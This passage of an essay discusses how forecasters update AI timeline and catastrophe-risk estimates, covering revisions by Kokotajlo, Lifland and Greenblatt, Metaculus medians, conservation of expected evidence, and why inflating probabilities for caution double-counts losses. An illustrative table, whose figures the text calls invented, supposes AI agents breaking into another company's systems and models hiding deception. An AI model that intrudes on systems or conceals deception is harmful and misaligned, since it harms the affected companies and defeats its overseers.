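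In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their timelines again. Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project announced the change with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" When it later compared events with the scenario, it also found progress closer to the scenario's pace than before.

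Kokotajlo may have counted one piece of evidence twice when he shortened his timelines. He had thought that an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, and he cut this to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The change removes 1.6 doublings of the time horizon, or about six months at his new doubling time. The same model's measured horizon also contributed to his shorter doubling time. He therefore double counted if the model impressed him because its horizon was long, but not if it impressed him because it was more useful than he expected for a model with that horizon.

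The project handled another piece of evidence well. Some researchers at AI companies still expected automated AI research even sooner than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, and the project gave this a little weight. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected an automated coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt the prediction, so some researchers expecting it must count slightly in its favour.

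Greenblatt has changed direction even more clearly. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. After GPT-5 came out that August, he cut this to 15%, as he explained in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Progress on METR's tasks that year had been about 50% faster than the historical average. But he had thought it quite possible that companies would reach eight-hour tasks by then through much larger training runs, and they hadn't. Someone who counted only bad news would probably not have lengthened their timeline in a year of unusually fast progress, as he did.

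By March 2026 he had raised the figure to a little under 30%, perhaps 26%. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten his expectations, but he didn't think this meant much by itself, since some models are bound to be large improvements. He was more impressed when Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. In the same article for Redwood Research he listed evidence for longer timelines, including AI's judgment, which he thought was poor and improving much more slowly than its ability to work independently. He also admitted that his numbers were unstable, and that a week of further thought had already lengthened his timeline somewhat.

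Greenblatt's two revisions nearly cancel. Going from 25% to 15% roughly halves the odds, and going from 15% to 26% doubles them. A reader of the first article asked whether he was reacting too much to a single model, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. The reversal makes that question look fair, but it doesn't prove that he overreacted. His two revisions add up to a movement of 0.022 by Augenblick and Rabin's measure, while a forecaster who starts at 25% should expect 0.19 by the time the question resolves.

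The Metaculus median for AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later. About 12 of those 28 months may reflect only the passage of time. If forecasters think AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year that begins without it, their median moves a year later with every year that passes. The median wait grew from six and a half years to a little under eight, so in that case only about 16 months of the change needs another explanation.

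There were real reasons to lengthen timelines. Many people had hoped that training models to reason about mathematics and code would also make them good at messier work, such as organising an event, but by late 2025 it mostly hadn't. More than two-thirds of the gain from reasoning models also appeared to come from letting them think for longer, and companies didn't have enough chips to repeat that increase in thinking time. In February 2026, opinion swung back towards shorter timelines. 80,000 Hours judged that the calm of October 2025 and the new excitement were both probably overdone.

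It's hard to tell balanced updating from overreaction by looking at reversals alone. A forecaster who has moved both ways does respond to good news, but someone who overreacts to all news will also move both ways. Nordhaus's test could separate the two over many questions, but one or two reversals each from a few public figures are not enough data for it.

We can at least check whether new evidence caused each reversal. Greenblatt had new evidence, since he shortened his timeline again after seeing models that didn't exist when he lengthened it. If a forecaster reverses without new evidence, the earlier revision was probably too large. By this standard, swings in the general mood look less justified than the individual forecasters' revisions, because the ECI rose at about the same pace throughout. But pessimists in late 2025 doubted that this pace could last, and steady growth so far doesn't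 settle whether it will.

A balanced forecaster doesn't have to update in both directions equally often. If AI keeps progressing faster than expected, a forecaster who reasons well will mostly shorten their timelines, so a record of updates in one direction doesn't prove bias.

### Deciding in advance what would be reassuring

The most useful remedy is to write down, before any news arrives, what would lower the estimate and by how much. Someone who can't name anything that would lower their estimate isn't basing it on evidence. Carlsmith lists several developments that might comfort a worried person, including a long slump in AI progress, major advances in understanding what happens inside models, and methods that let people supervise behaviour too complex for them to follow.

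The next table shows how such a list might look for a forecaster who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 10%. The figures are invented.

| Possible news in the next year | Chance | Risk estimate if it happens | Risk estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers reliably detect hidden deception in an independent test | 30% | 5% | 12.1% |
| AI agents break into another company's systems | 60% | 11% | 8.5% |
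| No model beats the ECI record for nine months | 10% | 7% | 10.3% |

The forecaster chooses the first two numbers in each row, and conservation of expected evidence fixes the last. So a forecaster who thinks another break-in would raise the risk to 11% has already agreed that a year without one should lower it to 8.5%. When the year ends quietly, they only have to look at the table. (The rows can't simply be added together, because each assumes that the forecaster learns nothing else.)

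Revising on a regular schedule also helps, because a forecaster who revises only after major releases will mostly be looking at evidence of fast progress. The AI Futures Project plans to review its timelines every quarter, so its forecast can change after a quiet quarter as well as a busy one.

When a result comes that nobody anticipated, a forecaster can imagine the opposite result. If a time horizon twice as long as expected would shorten their timeline by a year, they can ask what they would have done if it had been half as long as expected. If they would have blamed the measurement, they should have the same doubts about the actual result.

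A forecaster who discovers a bias has to correct the current estimate as well as future updates. Suppose the forecaster who went from 20% to 89% starts giving good news its full weight. If good and bad news balance from then on, the estimate will stay near 89%, because it still contains the old error. To remove the error, they need to start again from 20% and reweigh all 20 pieces of news.

### Caution without pessimism

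Some people deliberately give bad news more weight, because underestimating a catastrophe would be far worse than overestimating one. That is a good reason to take precautions, but not to raise the estimate. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion. It's worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 3%, so a forecaster who puts the chance at 20% already has ample reason to buy it. If they inflate the estimate to 89%, they will also be willing to pay $80 billion for a safeguard that is worth only $20 billion. The calculation already includes the size of the loss, so raising the probability because the loss is large counts it twice.

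Alexander thinks dramatic events matter less as evidence than as occasions for people who already share a concern to act together, because each expects the others to join in. A government adviser who thought AI agents were poorly controlled before the summer of 2026 could therefore reasonably wait for an incident before proposing new rules, even if the incident barely changed the adviser's own risk estimate.

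Exaggerated pessimism can also lead people to neglect long-term safety work. At a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, it makes sense to start an eight-year safety research programme, or to train students who will do their best work in the late 2030s. Someone who has reached 89% by discounting good news may abandon both, leaving people without that work if AGI arrives in 2040.
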